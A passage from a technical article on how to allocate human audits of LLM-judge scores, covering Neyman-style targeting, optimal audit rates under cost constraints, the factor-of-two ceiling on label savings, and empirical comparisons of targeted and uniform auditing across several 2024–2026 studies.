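| Judge's stated uncertainty | low | high |
| Expected squared error, g | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Label variance, σ² | 0.01 | 0.09 |

An evaluator who allocates audits by the judge's uncertainty or by σ² would favor the technical questions, while one who uses g would favor the refunds. The right choice depends on whether the evaluator corrects the raw judge score or a prediction with the bias already removed. The following table gives the variance of the corrected score for one output at an audit rate of 10%.

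| Audit rule | π for refunds | π for technical questions | Variance with the raw score | Variance with the bias removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.100 | 0.100 | 1.22 | 0.50 |
| Proportional to √g | 0.116 | 0.084 | 1.19 | 0.58 |
| Proportional to σ | 0.050 | 0.150 | 1.92 | 0.40 |

Each targeted rule beats the other rules when used with its own estimator, but does worse than uniform auditing when used with the other estimator. Removing the bias also reduces the variance far more than reallocating the audits does. It cuts the variance by 59% under uniform auditing, and auditing in proportion to σ cuts it by another fifth. Once the evaluator knows that the judge scores refund answers 0.4 too high, further audits of those answers mostly confirm it.

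Even a constant error adds variance, because the number of audits is random. With 1,000 refund answers and an audit probability of 0.1, the draws produce 100 labels on average but could easily produce 110. Each label counts as ten outputs, so 110 labels count as 1,100, and a constant error of 0.40 is estimated as 0.44. Subtracting the known bias first leaves only small residuals, so variation in the number of labels changes the estimate less.

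Neyman's surveys did not have this problem because they drew a fixed number from each stratum and averaged within it, so the original rule uses the standard deviation around the stratum's own mean. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) takes the same approach. After a pilot of ten labels per stratum, it distributes the remaining labels in proportion to each stratum's number of unlabeled outputs times the estimated standard deviation of its correct-or-incorrect labels.

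The right quantity for the corrected score that uses the raw judge score F is therefore √g. If a fitted prediction replaces F, the prediction's squared error matters instead, and it approaches σ² as the fit improves. *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (Kluger and Bates, 2026) puts an adjustable weight on the cheap measurement. For estimating a mean, the relevant quantity is the label minus the weighted score, after subtracting each one's average, so a judge error that is the same on all outputs cancels, but an error that affects only refund requests does not.

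Gao and colleagues base their audit rule on σ. Their estimator fits an intercept and a weight for the predicted label, so a constant shift or a stretched scale in the predictions does not increase the variance in large samples. The error that remains after this fit adds at most (1 − π_min)/π_min times the prediction's mean squared error to the variance. When the floor π_min is 0.05, the multiplier is 19, so a prediction that is typically off by 0.1 could add up to 0.19, which would increase the refund example's variance of 0.40 by almost half. An evaluator with few labels may not have a prediction good enough to justify auditing by σ, and should then use the prediction's own squared error, which includes its remaining bias.

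Gao and colleagues advise learning σ from audited labels instead of relying on the judge's uncertainty or on disagreement among judges. In the refund example, the judge's uncertainty would have been a good stand-in for σ only because reviewers happened to disagree most where the judge was uncertain, and it would have been a poor guide to g. Judges can also agree on answers that reviewers rate very differently.

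More judges can still help, because σ² depends on the information already recorded about each answer. If a second judge's scores explain some of the differences between the technical answers, the labels vary less around their predicted values, and each audit leaves less uncertainty. Gao and colleagues prove that extra information can never increase the lowest achievable variance when m and σ are known. When m and σ are estimated, extra information can increase the variance, because there is more to fit with the same labels.

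They also show that if σ were known in advance, a rule that reacted to earlier results could not achieve a smaller audit term than a fixed rule with the same budget. When the aim is to estimate a mean, adapting the rule helps only to find out where labels vary. An evaluator who passes through the outputs once has to learn this while auditing, so the early audits follow a poor rule, and the evaluator cannot go back to skipped outputs. If the outputs are stored, the evaluator can collect labels in several waves, as Kluger and Bates do, and each new wave can include outputs that earlier ones left unlabeled.

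The March version of Ao and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about these quantities. At one point it describes the audit probability as proportional to the variance of the residual, which would give no gain over uniform auditing for an unbiased judge. A nearby formula uses the square of the average residual and so leaves out σ². Under that formula, a judge whose large errors cancel out would seem to need no audits. The theorem and its proof use √g, and anyone implementing the method should follow those.

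### Different rates for different systems

Because g depends on both the system and the input, the same case can call for a different audit probability for each system. Ao and colleagues give the example of a judge that marks down concise triage notes that are clinically correct but unusual in style. Suppose system 1 writes full notes, which the judge scores fairly accurately, and system 2 writes concise ones. Suppose also that each system handles equal numbers of routine and urgent cases, and that the overall audit rate is 10%.

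| System | Cases | Typical judge error, √g | Audit probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, full notes | Routine | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 1, full notes | Urgent | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 2, concise notes | Routine | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| 2, concise notes | Urgent | 0.4 | 0.16 |

A routine note from system 2 gets more audits than an urgent one from system 1. A rule based only on urgency would not produce this allocation.

The evaluator should also let the two systems share one audit budget. Ao and colleagues state their March theorem for a single system with its own audit rate, and applying it separately would give each system 10%. If the systems are evaluated on separate cases, the variance of the difference between their estimated means is the sum of their two variances. Uniform auditing gives audit terms that add up to 1.50. Targeting within each system, at 10% each, lowers the sum only to 1.45. With a shared budget,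 where system 1 has an audit rate of 6% and system 2 one of 14%, the sum is 1.25. (If one human label scores both systems' notes on the same case, the errors can partly cancel, and the best rule depends on the difference between the residuals.)

System 2 may need the higher audit rate only temporarily. If the judge underscores all concise notes by about the same amount, a prediction fitted to system 2's early labels can correct the error, and the audit rate can then fall to the level the label variance justifies. If the judge scores some concise notes too low and others too high, and no recorded information distinguishes them, σ will stay large and system 2 will keep needing more than its share of the labels.

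## How many human labels are worth buying

In the examples so far, the overall audit rate was given, usually as 10%, but an evaluator with a fixed budget can choose it. A lower rate leaves money for more outputs, but each audited residual then has to represent more unaudited ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues worked out the best compromise for estimating a single system's mean, not for choosing the best system.

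### The best constant rate

Suppose every output has the same audit probability ρ, and let M be the judge's mean squared error, E[(Y − F)²]. One output then costs c_F + ρ·c_Y on average, and its corrected score has a variance of Var(Y) − M + M/ρ. A budget of B pays for B/(c_F + ρ·c_Y) outputs, so the variance of the estimated mean is

(c_F + ρ·c_Y) × (Var(Y) − M + M/ρ) / B.

The best rate is therefore the one with the smallest product of cost and variance, whatever the size of the budget. Multiplying out the product leaves two terms that depend on ρ. One of them, c_Y·ρ·(Var(Y) − M), grows with the audit rate, and the other, c_F·M/ρ, shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

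ρ = √[(c_F/c_Y) × M/(Var(Y) − M)].

Angelopoulos and colleagues write G for the judge score, H for the human label, and c_g and c_h for their costs. Because of the square root, the rate only halves if reviews become four times as expensive.

In this example, a system passes half of its cases, so Var(Y) is 0.25. A judge score costs 1 unit and a human label costs 20. The table shows what it takes to estimate the pass rate with a standard error of 0.02.

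| | Audit rate | Cost × variance | Outputs | Human labels | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only, no judge | 100% | 5.0 | 625 | 625 | 12,500 |
| Judge with M = 0.10 | 18% | 3.2 | 1,744 | 318 | 8,114 |
| Judge with M = 0.05 | 11% | 2.1 | 1,618 | 181 | 5,236 |

The exact audit rate matters little. With M = 0.10, any rate between 10% and 30% keeps the cost within about 6% of the minimum. An evaluator who mistakenly believed M was 0.05, and so audited 11% of the outputs, would pay only 4% more than the minimum.

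Buying far too few labels is more expensive. At 5% the cost is a third above the minimum, and some evaluations label at about that rate. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) derives a similar square-root law for splitting a budget between judge scores and the labels that calibrate them. In its main test, a label cost 16 times as much as a judge score, and with 5% of outputs labeled, calibration uncertainty made up around 90% of the variance. Under the paper's law, these figures imply that the best share to label was about 17%.

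The formula assumes an unlimited supply of outputs. If only 1,000 are available, reaching the same standard error with the M = 0.10 evaluator requires auditing 40% of them, which costs 9,000 units. The best audit rate is also higher when outputs are expensive to produce. If running the system costs 4 units per output, c_F rises to 5 and the best rate rises to 41%. The saving over human labels alone then falls from 35% to 13%, because the corrected score requires more outputs than human labels do.

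A judge can also be too inaccurate to be worth paying for. Once M reaches c_Y/(c_F + c_Y) of Var(Y), which is 0.238 in this example, the best rate is 1 and Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend labeling everything. The evaluator should actually give up on the judge a little sooner, because their calculation keeps paying for judge scores even when people label every output. With M = 0.22, the formula gives a rate of 61% and a product of 5.16, which is worse than the 5.0 from labels alone. The two options cost the same when

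√(M/Var(Y)) = (c_Y − c_F)/(c_Y + c_F),

which puts the limit here at M = 0.205. A fitted prediction in place of the raw score lowers M and can bring a badly biased judge back under this limit.

### When the rate can vary between outputs

If the evaluator can predict where the judge errs, the best policy follows the Neyman rule up to a point and then reviews everything. Let g again be the expected squared error of outputs that look alike before review, and τ a threshold for √g. Then

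π = γ√g if √g is at most τ, and π = 1 otherwise.

For a given threshold, the best multiplier is

γ = √[(c_F/c_Y + P(√g > τ)) / (Var(Y) − E[g·1{√g ≤ τ}])],

unless this exceeds 1/τ, in which case γ = 1/τ. The expectation in the denominator counts only the outputs at or below the threshold. Outputs above it always get a human label, so their judge errors no longer add to the variance, but their reviews become a fixed part of the cost. No formula gives the best τ. The evaluator tries a range of values, calculates the product of cost and variance for each, and keeps the lowest.

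With no outputs above the threshold, the multiplier is √[(c_F/c_Y)/(Var(Y) − M)]. For labels between 0 and 1, √g can't exceed 1, so the cap matters only if Var(Y) − M is smaller than c_F/c_Y. If a human label costs 20 times as much as a judge rating, the cap matters only when M is within 0.05 of Var(Y), which means the judge looks nearly worthless on average.

Such a judge may still be good on some outputs. Suppose g is 0.01 on half of them and 0.45 on the other half, so that M is 0.23. At a constant audit rate, the product is at least 5.2, and the evaluator would do better without the judge. The threshold policy audits 15% of the first half and all of the second, which lowers the product to 3.5, 30% below its value with human labels alone.

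### Savings in experiments, and the cost of starting cold

Angelopoulos and colleagues first compared the policies on simulated data, where they knew M, Var(Y) and g exactly. The saving over expensive labels alone shrank as M grew, both for normally distributed labels and for yes/no labels. As expected, the variable policy beat the constant rate only when the judge's errors were uneven. There is less to gain with yes/no labels. In the example with M = 0.10, an evaluator who knew which yes/no verdicts were wrong would still pay 14% of the cost of human labels alone.

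The best result on real data came from Chatbot Arena, where the task was to estimate how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 from 1,073 comparisons. Each expensive label was the majority verdict of ten evaluations by Gemini 1.5 Flash, not a human judgment. A small Gemma model trained on comparisons between other systems provided the cheap scores, and those same comparisons were used to set the audit policy. To reach a root-mean-square error of 0.05, the variable-rate policy needed about 40% of the budget that expensive labels alone required. On a subset containing only the comparisons where Gemma was most and least certain, it needed about 50%, but its advantage over a constant audit rate was larger.

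An evaluator often has no related data to take the settings from. For that case, Angelopoulos and colleagues labeled the first 200 outputs in full and estimated the settings from those. They ran this version on Chatbot Arena and three other datasets:

- AQA, where people had marked whether an answer was correct and supported by its source
- the image collection ImageNet
- Seahorse, a set of multilingual summaries with human ratings.

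Both policies still beat expensive labels alone, but by smaller margins. On Seahorse the gains were small even with ideal settings, because the judge was weak. On AQA, ImageNet and the full Chatbot Arena data, the variable policy was little or no better than the constant-rate policy.

The budgets in these comparisons exclude the first 200 labels. All methods received them, so the comparison is fair, but it overstates how much an evaluator would save. One hundred yes/no labels are always enough for a root-mean-square error of 0.05, so an evaluator who wanted that precision would reach it before the policy started. In the example with M = 0.10 and a standard error of 0.02, labeling the first 200 outputs reduces the saving from 35% to 22%, even if the evaluator uses those labels in the final estimate. Starting with 50 would reduce it only to 32%. Fifty labels give only a rough estimate of M,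 but that is enough to set a constant rate.

A variable policy needs much more information, because it depends on g for each kind of output. Underestimating g is more dangerous than overestimating it, because it makes π too small. Angelopoulos and colleagues also ran an ideal policy that used each output's actual error, and it often did far better than the estimated one. They take this as a reason to work on better uncertainty estimates. Better estimates can't close the whole gap, though, because the actual error depends on a label that nobody has seen before the audit.

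### The factor-of-two ceiling

If judge scores were free, the evaluator could score any number of outputs, and the best constant audit rate would fall towards zero. The number of human labels needed would settle at M divided by the target variance, compared with Var(Y) divided by the target variance when using labels alone. With M = 0.10 and a standard error of 0.02, that is 250 labels instead of 625. Under uniform auditing, the judge can therefore cut the number of labels by a factor of at most Var(Y)/M, however many outputs it scores.

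Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this factor cannot exceed 2 when the judge is no more accurate than the system it is judging. They consider yes-or-no labels and assume that the judge agrees with the label on at least 50% of outputs, and that this agreement rate is no higher than the system's true pass rate θ. The assumption fits a new model that is better than its judge, on a task where marking an answer is about as hard as producing one.

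The argument is shortest for a judge that gives calibrated probabilities, so that 70% of the outputs with a score of 0.7 really pass. An output with score F then has an expected squared error of F(1 − F). The probability that the judge gave to the true label is, on average, F² + (1 − F)², which equals 1 − 2F(1 − F). Averaged over all outputs, this "soft agreement" is 1 − 2M. If it is no higher than θ, then M is at least (1 − θ)/2. The variance of a yes/no label is θ(1 − θ), so

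Var(Y)/M ≤ 2θ ≤ 2.

The result also holds for uncalibrated scores, since recalibrating a score can't weaken its correlation with the label. For yes/no verdicts, Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased estimator does better with the same random sample of labels. The best possible factor is 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between verdict and label. Under their assumption, r² is at most one half.

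The limit is 2 only for systems that are almost always right, and it falls to 1.6 for a system that passes 80% of the time. It can be as low as 1.125 if the system gets everything right that the judge would, and more, because with two possible answers the judge would share every mistake the system makes and mark it as correct. A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee savings. If a system passes 90% of the time, a judge that passes a random 90% of outputs agrees with the human labels 82% of the time but doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

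The total cost falls by a smaller percentage than the number of human labels, because judge scores also cost money. If a human label costs 20 times as much as a judge score, a judge at the ceiling saves at most 25% of the cost of using human labels alone, and at most 14% if the system passes 80% of the time. The judges in the earlier table saved more because they were much better than the system. The system passed half of its cases, while a calibrated judge with M = 0.10 has a soft agreement of 80%.

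Dorner and colleagues tested the ceiling on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot answers. With yes/no verdicts, the factor exceeded 2 only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. It stayed below 2 even when GPT-4 judged the somewhat weaker Llama 3 70B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts raised the factor in every case, but it stayed below 2 for systems about as good as the judge.

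Those models date from 2024 or earlier. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* tested newer ones, having each of eight models mark the other seven's answers. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the judge saved labels in only 6 of the 56 pairs. The largest saving was a factor of 1.45, for GPT-5.5 marking the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. On MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images, the judge saved no labels in any pair.

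This test understates how much judges can help, because it uses labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and then inverts those rates to recover the accuracy. When Claude Sonnet 5 graded GPT-5.5, it was right 84% of the time, but the factor was 0.25, so the method needed four times as many labels as a plain random sample. The same figures imply a factor of roughly 1.2 for a corrected score that gives the judge the best weight, which is still a small saving. Sometimes there is no saving. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) used a language model to predict people's answers to 68 survey questions, and the best weight for the predictions was zero on 38% of the questions.

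### Ways past the ceiling

The proof does not cover tasks on which judging is easier than doing. If the judge makes half as many errors as the system, the ceiling rises from 2 to 4. Judging may well be easier when the judge can run tests on a program or look up a quotation, even if the system is the stronger model.

Targeted auditing can also exceed the ceiling, because the proof assumes that labels come from a uniform random sample. Suppose a judge gives calibrated scores of 0.99 to four fifths of the outputs and 0.5 to the rest. The soft agreement is 88%, below the system's 89% pass rate, so the ceiling applies to uniform auditing. If judge scores were free, uniform auditing would reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of 1.7, and the Neyman rule would reduce it by a factor of 3.0. If a human label costs 20 times as much as a judge score, uniform auditing cuts total cost by 16%.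 The best targeted policy cuts it by 48%, auditing 11% of the outputs scored 0.99 and 57% of the rest.

This saving depends heavily on the 0.99 being right. If the confident group passes only 90% of the time, the same targeted policy costs 38% more than using no judge, because each failure in that group gets a large weight in the estimate.

Dorner and colleagues tried to get a larger factor by dividing MMLU into its 57 subjects. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the factor stayed below 2 in every subject. When those models judged GPT-4, the factor exceeded 2 in six subjects with one judge and in one subject with the other. They calculated the factor separately for each subject, so these results leave out any gain from moving labels between subjects. The results also don't show whether choosing individual outputs by their expected error would help.

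Adding more LLM judges has limited benefit. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models label sentences and short stories that many people had already labeled. The whole panel estimated the distribution of human labels on each item only as accurately as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn human labels would. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same pattern of errors would raise this only to between 2.4 and 4.0, because the models share many mistakes that averaging doesn't remove.

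Larger savings are possible if several systems can share one set of labels. Landesberg and Narayan fitted the relation between judge score and label on one system and applied it to five, with GPT-5 supplying the labels. They report 99% accuracy in ranking pairs of systems at a fourteenth of the cost, apparently compared with labeling every output of all five. Most evaluations need far fewer labels than that, so the result doesn't contradict the ceiling. The larger difficulty is that judge bias can differ between systems. The fitted relation held for three of the other four systems but was off by 0.31 on the last, which the researchers had deliberately made unhelpful. They found this error from a small sample of that system's own labels, so every system needs some labels even when the calibration is shared.

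## Does targeting beat uniform auditing in practice?

Using the Neyman rule requires knowing how large the judge's errors are on each kind of output, which an evaluator can learn only from human labels. The evaluator therefore has to estimate the errors from the first audits and use those estimates to choose later ones. In experiments, targeting has cut costs by anywhere from zero to half, and on one dataset it made the results unreliable.

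### Learning where to audit

Gao and colleagues give a complete procedure for one system whose outputs arrive one at a time. After a burn-in, the first 30 labels collected at a uniform rate, the evaluator repeats these steps, using only earlier data to fit the models and set τ:

1. Fit one model that predicts the human label and another that predicts its square. The predicted square minus the square of the predicted label is an estimate of the label variance σ².
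2. Estimate σ for every output seen so far, audited or not, and divide it by a constant τ. Choose τ so that the resulting probabilities, kept between the audit floor and 1, average to the audit rate.
3. Estimate σ for the new output, divide it by τ, apply the same limits and draw.

The fitting step weights each label by 1/π, where π is its audit probability. Otherwise the models would learn mostly from the kinds of output that earlier versions of the rule were most likely to select. Choosing τ requires no labels. Suppose the estimated σ is 0.5 for a fifth of the outputs and 0.2 for the rest, and the audit rate is 10%. The average σ is 0.26, so τ is 0.26/0.1 = 2.6, and dividing each σ by τ gives audit probabilities of about 0.19 and 0.08. In their experiments, Gao and colleagues refit the models every 50 outputs and usually set the floor at 0.05.

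Thirty labels are too few to find rare failures reliably. If 24 of them come from a group in which one output in twenty fails, there is a 29% chance that all 24 pass. The models will then estimate σ as near zero for that group, although it is actually 0.22, and the evaluator will audit the group as rarely as the floor allows.

Zrnic and Candès mix targeted and uniform auditing equally by default, which limits the damage from poor targeting. It also moderates their uncertainty score, which targets too strongly when used alone. Suppose the predicted chance of a pass is 0.50 for half of the outputs and 0.95 for the other half, and both predictions are right. The score alone would give the uncertain outputs ten times as many audits as the others, raising the audit term by 34% compared with uniform auditing. The best ratio, given by the Neyman rule, is 2.3, and any ratio above 5.3 is worse than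 uniform auditing. Mixing brings the ratio to 2.4 and cuts the audit term by 13%, almost as much as the Neyman rule does. If the confident predictions are 0.99 instead of 0.95, the mix cuts the audit term by 28%, compared with a best possible cut of 31%.

### What a wrong estimate costs

Suppose 5% of the outputs look safe, so the evaluator audits them at a rate of 1%, but the judge's true squared error on them is 0.5. They add 0.05 × 0.5/0.01 = 2.5 to the audit term. The entire audit term under uniform auditing was 1.5 in the earlier two-segment example, so a mistake about one output in twenty can add more to the term than targeting could ever remove. The same outputs would add 0.25 at a uniform rate of 10%, and 0.45 under an equal mix of the targeted and uniform rules, which would audit them at 5.5%.

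The opposite mistake does much less harm. If the evaluator needlessly audits 5% of the outputs at a 20% rate, the rate for the others falls only from 10% to 9.5%, which raises their part of the audit term by about 6%.

In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) estimated the share of fraud in a set of 142,404 credit card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. Their prediction model made a serious mistake on 39 of those 223, giving them a fraud probability below 1%. With labels for 2.5% of the transactions, 95% confidence intervals contained the true share in 64.6%, 82.0% and 63.4% of runs for three targeted methods, compared with 92.1% for uniform auditing.

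All three targeted methods already included the equal mix with a uniform rule. In the two whose audit rules Wu and colleagues spell out, the mix gave each transaction at least about a 1.25% chance of being labeled. If the 39 misjudged frauds had only that minimum chance, about six runs in ten would include none of them, compared with fewer than four in ten under uniform auditing. Runs that include none tend to underestimate both the fraud rate and the margin of error. Wu and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis. They also point out that a uniform sample of this size would contain only about 5.6 frauds on average, too few for the usual intervals to be reliable.

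### The evidence for targeting

In 2024, Zrnic and Candès found that targeted audits could give much narrower intervals than uniform audits if the uncertainty scores reflected the model's actual errors. The largest saving reported since then is in the March version of Ao and colleagues' paper, where Neyman-style auditing cut total cost by about 48 to 50% in simulations compared with uniform auditing.

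If the audit rate stayed the same, a 48% saving would require, for example, a judge that is nearly perfect on half the outputs and equally bad on all the rest. Part of the saving may come from auditing less overall, as in the paper's two-segment test. In that test, the rule that had to learn the variances saved only 7.8%, so an evaluator should treat 48% as a best case.

Gao and colleagues tested their method on real human labels. On 10,000 contests from Chatbot Arena, they estimated how often the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with the human voters, using the scores of three cheaper judges as a guide. Their method needed about 870 labels on average to get an interval 0.10 wide, while the strongest competing method needed about 1,100. For the political leaning of news articles the numbers were 483 and 566, and for the share of headlines containing misinformation they were 616 and 742.

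In all three cases the strongest competitor also targets its audits, so these figures don't compare targeted with uniform auditing. The methods also calculate their intervals differently. Gao and colleagues separated the two effects only in a simulation. Replacing uniform auditing with the learned rule, while keeping their own intervals, reduced the number of labels by 10.4%. Replacing a standard interval method with their own, while keeping uniform auditing, reduced it by 36.4%. (The target widths were slightly different, 0.06 and 0.07.) Most of the advantage in the simulation therefore came from the intervals.

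The same simulation also compares the methods when each one processes all 10,000 outputs and calculates one ordinary 95% interval at the end. The table gives the average interval width over 500 runs.

| Audit rate | Uniform | Equal mix of targeted and uniform | Robust sampling | Gao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.076 | 0.070 |
| 10% | 0.052 | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.049 |
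| 15% | 0.042 | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.039 |
| 20% | 0.037 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.034 |

The equal mix is Zrnic and Candès's rule, and robust sampling is a safer variant of it, explained at the end of this section. The first three methods use the same kind of corrected score, so the differences between them come mostly from the audit rule. At these widths, a difference of 0.001 corresponds to roughly 4 or 5% of the labels, and rounding alone could account for much of that difference.

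The learned rule did almost as well as one given the true σ, but the budget allowed for around 2,000 labels, many more than most evaluations have.

Gao and colleagues also tried auditing by the judges' uncertainty, which did about as well as uniform auditing, and by the judges' disagreement, which did markedly worse. The uncertainty test was not quite fair, though. Their score was p(1 − p), where p is the judges' average prediction. If p is well calibrated, this score is the label variance, and auditing by the variance could not have beaten uniform auditing, however good the judges were. Auditing by its square root might have done better.

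### The evidence against targeting

In *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, Sfyraki and Wang (2026) ran Zrnic and Candès's published code and changed only the weight on the uniform rule. When estimating an approval rate from a survey taken after the 2020 US presidential election, purely uniform auditing gave slightly narrower intervals than the default mix of uniform and targeted auditing. On wine ratings, text politeness scores and a simulated dataset, uniform auditing was about as good as the mix and often a little better.

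They also prove a theorem about rules that set the audit probability before seeing the current output. Such a rule can learn from earlier outputs, but at any given moment it gives easy and hard outputs the same chance of review. Because it can't target, it does best by auditing at the constant rate that spends the full budget, and the theorem shows that a standard learning algorithm ends up at exactly that rate. The theorem doesn't show whether looking at the output first helps. The experiments are the relevant evidence, because the mixed rule does look at the output and still gained nothing.

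Another comparison in the paper shows a gain that can be explained by retraining, without targeting. The mixed rule clearly beat a baseline called "uniform sampling", which Sfyraki and Wang took from Zrnic and Candès. The mixed rule retrains its prediction model as labels come in, but the baseline never updates its model, so this isn't a fair test of the audit rules, which would need the same predictions on both sides. Sfyraki and Wang's own rule, which also retrains the model but soon settles at a constant audit rate, beat the baseline by about as much.

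Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, found that either targeted or uniform auditing can be more precise on the same election survey. When they trained the prediction model on little data, targeted auditing was less precise than uniform auditing, and its precision varied much more between runs. In another test, they estimated the model's errors from an initial "burn-in" set of fully labeled cases. Targeting did much worse than uniform auditing when the burn-in was short, but overtook it as the burn-in grew. These failures are compatible with the original result, because targeting beats uniform auditing only when the error estimates are good enough.

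### How certain the predictions must be

Even with good error estimates, targeting often gains little when the labels are pass/fail. If an output passes with probability p, σ is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.50 when p is 50% and still 0.40 when p is 80%. An output that will probably pass therefore needs nearly as many audits as one with a 50% chance. The next table assumes that half of the outputs have a 50% chance of passing and that the evaluator knows all the probabilities exactly.

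| Chance of passing in the other half | σ in the other half | Best ratio of audit probabilities | Reduction in the audit term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.40 | 1.25 | 1% |
| 90% | 0.30 | 1.7 | 6% |
| 95% | 0.22 | 2.3 | 13% |
| 99% | 0.10 | 5.0 | 31% |

The reduction is 7% if the outputs' chances of passing are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and less than half a percent if they are spread evenly between 20 and 80%. Targeting can save a lot only if many outputs are almost certain to pass or almost certain to fail.

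Sfyraki and Wang give the formula that generates the labels in their simulated dataset, so this explanation can be tested there. With typical values for the random settings, a rule that knew every true probability would lower the audit term by about 12% and narrow the intervals by about 5%. The mixed rule could lose part of that gain. Its sequential version caps each targeted probability at the budget still unspent, so the targeted part can drop to zero after a run of uncertain outputs. A tie between the two rules is about what one would expect, and it doesn't mean that the square-root rule is wrong.

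Almost every transaction in the fraud data is nearly certain to be legitimate, which is when the formula gives the largest savings. But the formula assumes the probabilities are correct, and 39 confident mistakes among 142,404 transactions may have been enough to make the intervals unreliable. An evaluator who expects a large saving from targeting should therefore check the confident predictions especially carefully.

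### Safer ways to target

Li and colleagues' robust sampling method chooses a point between the targeted and uniform rules instead of always mixing them equally. They recommend making the audit probability proportional to π^(1 − w), where π is the targeted probability and w runs from 0 (fully targeted) to 1 (uniform). At w = 0.5, a ratio of 10 between two audit probabilities shrinks to about 3.2. If the targeted rule was mistakenly proportional to the squared error, w = 0.5 gives the Neyman rule.

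Minimizing the estimated variance is not a useful way to choose w when the targeted rule comes from the same error estimates. Neyman's rule is by definition the best one for those estimates, so the calculation always returns w = 0, even if the estimates are badly wrong. Li and colleagues instead minimize the worst variance that could occur if the true squared errors were within a Euclidean distance c of the estimated ones. This adds c × √(Σ 1/π²) to the estimated variance, a penalty that grows quickly when any audit probability π is very small. They set c by cross-validation, so poor estimates push the rule towards uniform auditing.

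In a small simulation with 7,000 outputs and 1,400 labels, the typical error was 1 in one region and 2 in the other, but the evaluator's estimates were 0.5 and 2.5. The targeted rule therefore sampled the second region at 5 times the rate of the first. The best ratio was 2, and any ratio above about 4 is worse than uniform auditing. As a result, the 1,400 targeted labels were only as informative as 1,213 uniformly drawn ones. With robust sampling, 1,400 labels were as informative as 1,491 uniformly drawn ones.

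On the election survey, robust sampling was never worse than either of the other rules, whatever the length of the burn-in. However, the theoretical guarantee holds only for large samples and accurate error estimates. In Gao and colleagues' simulation, robust sampling was slightly worse than uniform auditing at the lowest audit rate. Their version first labels 100 outputs in full, a fifth of the 500 labels allowed at that rate.

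On real data about the political leaning of articles, robust sampling finished with a narrower interval (0.049 wide) than uniform auditing and the other remaining methods (0.056 to 0.078). This is probably the best evidence that targeting can help with real labels, but it is not conclusive because the methods' intervals also respond differently to small audit probabilities.

### Choosing from the whole pool

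If all the outputs are already stored, the evaluator can audit them in any order. Wu and colleagues' method, Pro-Active Inference, draws each new audit from all the unlabeled outputs. The evaluator can therefore return to an output it passed over earlier, once new labels show that the model's predictions for similar outputs may be wrong. After each draw, the method estimates the system's mean by combining the known labels with predictions for the remaining outputs and adding a weighted correction from the newest label. The final estimate is the average of these estimates.

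The method collects exactly the planned number of labels, which helps when the judge mostly errs in one direction. As the refund example showed, a random number of audits turns even a constant bias into extra variance. Wu and colleagues calculate the effect for an ideal case in which the evaluator knows the size of every error. If b is the sum of the signed errors divided by the sum of their absolute values, fixing the number of labels lowers the variance by a fraction of about b². For example, if the judge scores too high by 300 points in total and too low by 100, b is 0.5 and the variance falls by about 25%. This gain doesn't depend on targeting, since uniform auditing with a fixed number of labels would also avoid the extra variance.

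Wu and colleagues also compared the methods on seven datasets besides the fraud data, labeling 2.5% to 25% of each. Pro-Active Inference beat uniform auditing that used the same prediction model on four of them and lost on three. On two of those three, it was even less precise than a uniform sample that used no predictions. The four successes include the two datasets closest to AI evaluation, where the task was to estimate the accuracy of about 2,200 language models on benchmark questions. The predictions for these two came from the results of earlier models on the same benchmarks, and Pro-Active Inference beat uniform auditing at every budget.

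The losses seem to come mainly from the way the model was updated. Wu and colleagues adjusted it after every label. The first adjustment was expected to make predictions worse on the three datasets where their method lost, and better on the three winning datasets where updates were possible. When they froze the model in their own method, the three losses to uniform auditing became wins and the three wins became losses. But they kept updating the model in the uniform method, so these results show how much updating matters and can't be used to judge which audit rule is better. On the remaining dataset, on protein structure, the predictions were fixed for all methods and Pro-Active Inference won at every budget, though even there it had the advantage of a fixed number of labels.

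Prediction-Powered Active Testing, a related method from 2026, offers some protection against harmful updates. In the version Wu and colleagues ran, new labels change the model that chooses the audits but not the model whose predictions enter the estimate. It also adjusts how much weight those predictions get. It beat Pro-Active Inference at every budget on the three datasets where updates did harm, but lost to it at most budgets on the other four.

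### Deciding whether to target

Before relying on targeting, an evaluator can use the labels from a uniform burn-in to estimate how much it might save. These labels are enough to roughly estimate the judge's squared error in a few broad groups, such as outputs with confident and unconfident scores, and the possible reduction, Var(√g)/E[g], can be calculated from those estimates. If the reduction is 10% and the plan is to buy 500 labels, targeting would save at most about 50 of them, or about $800 at the $16 per judgment estimated earlier for lawyers' time. For a saving of that size, many evaluators will prefer a uniform rule, which doesn't depend on an error model that could be wrong. If the possible reduction is 30% or more, targeting is worth the trouble, but the evaluator should keep a substantial uniform share and take some extra labels from the outputs with the lowest estimated error.

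## What makes a label informative about which system is better

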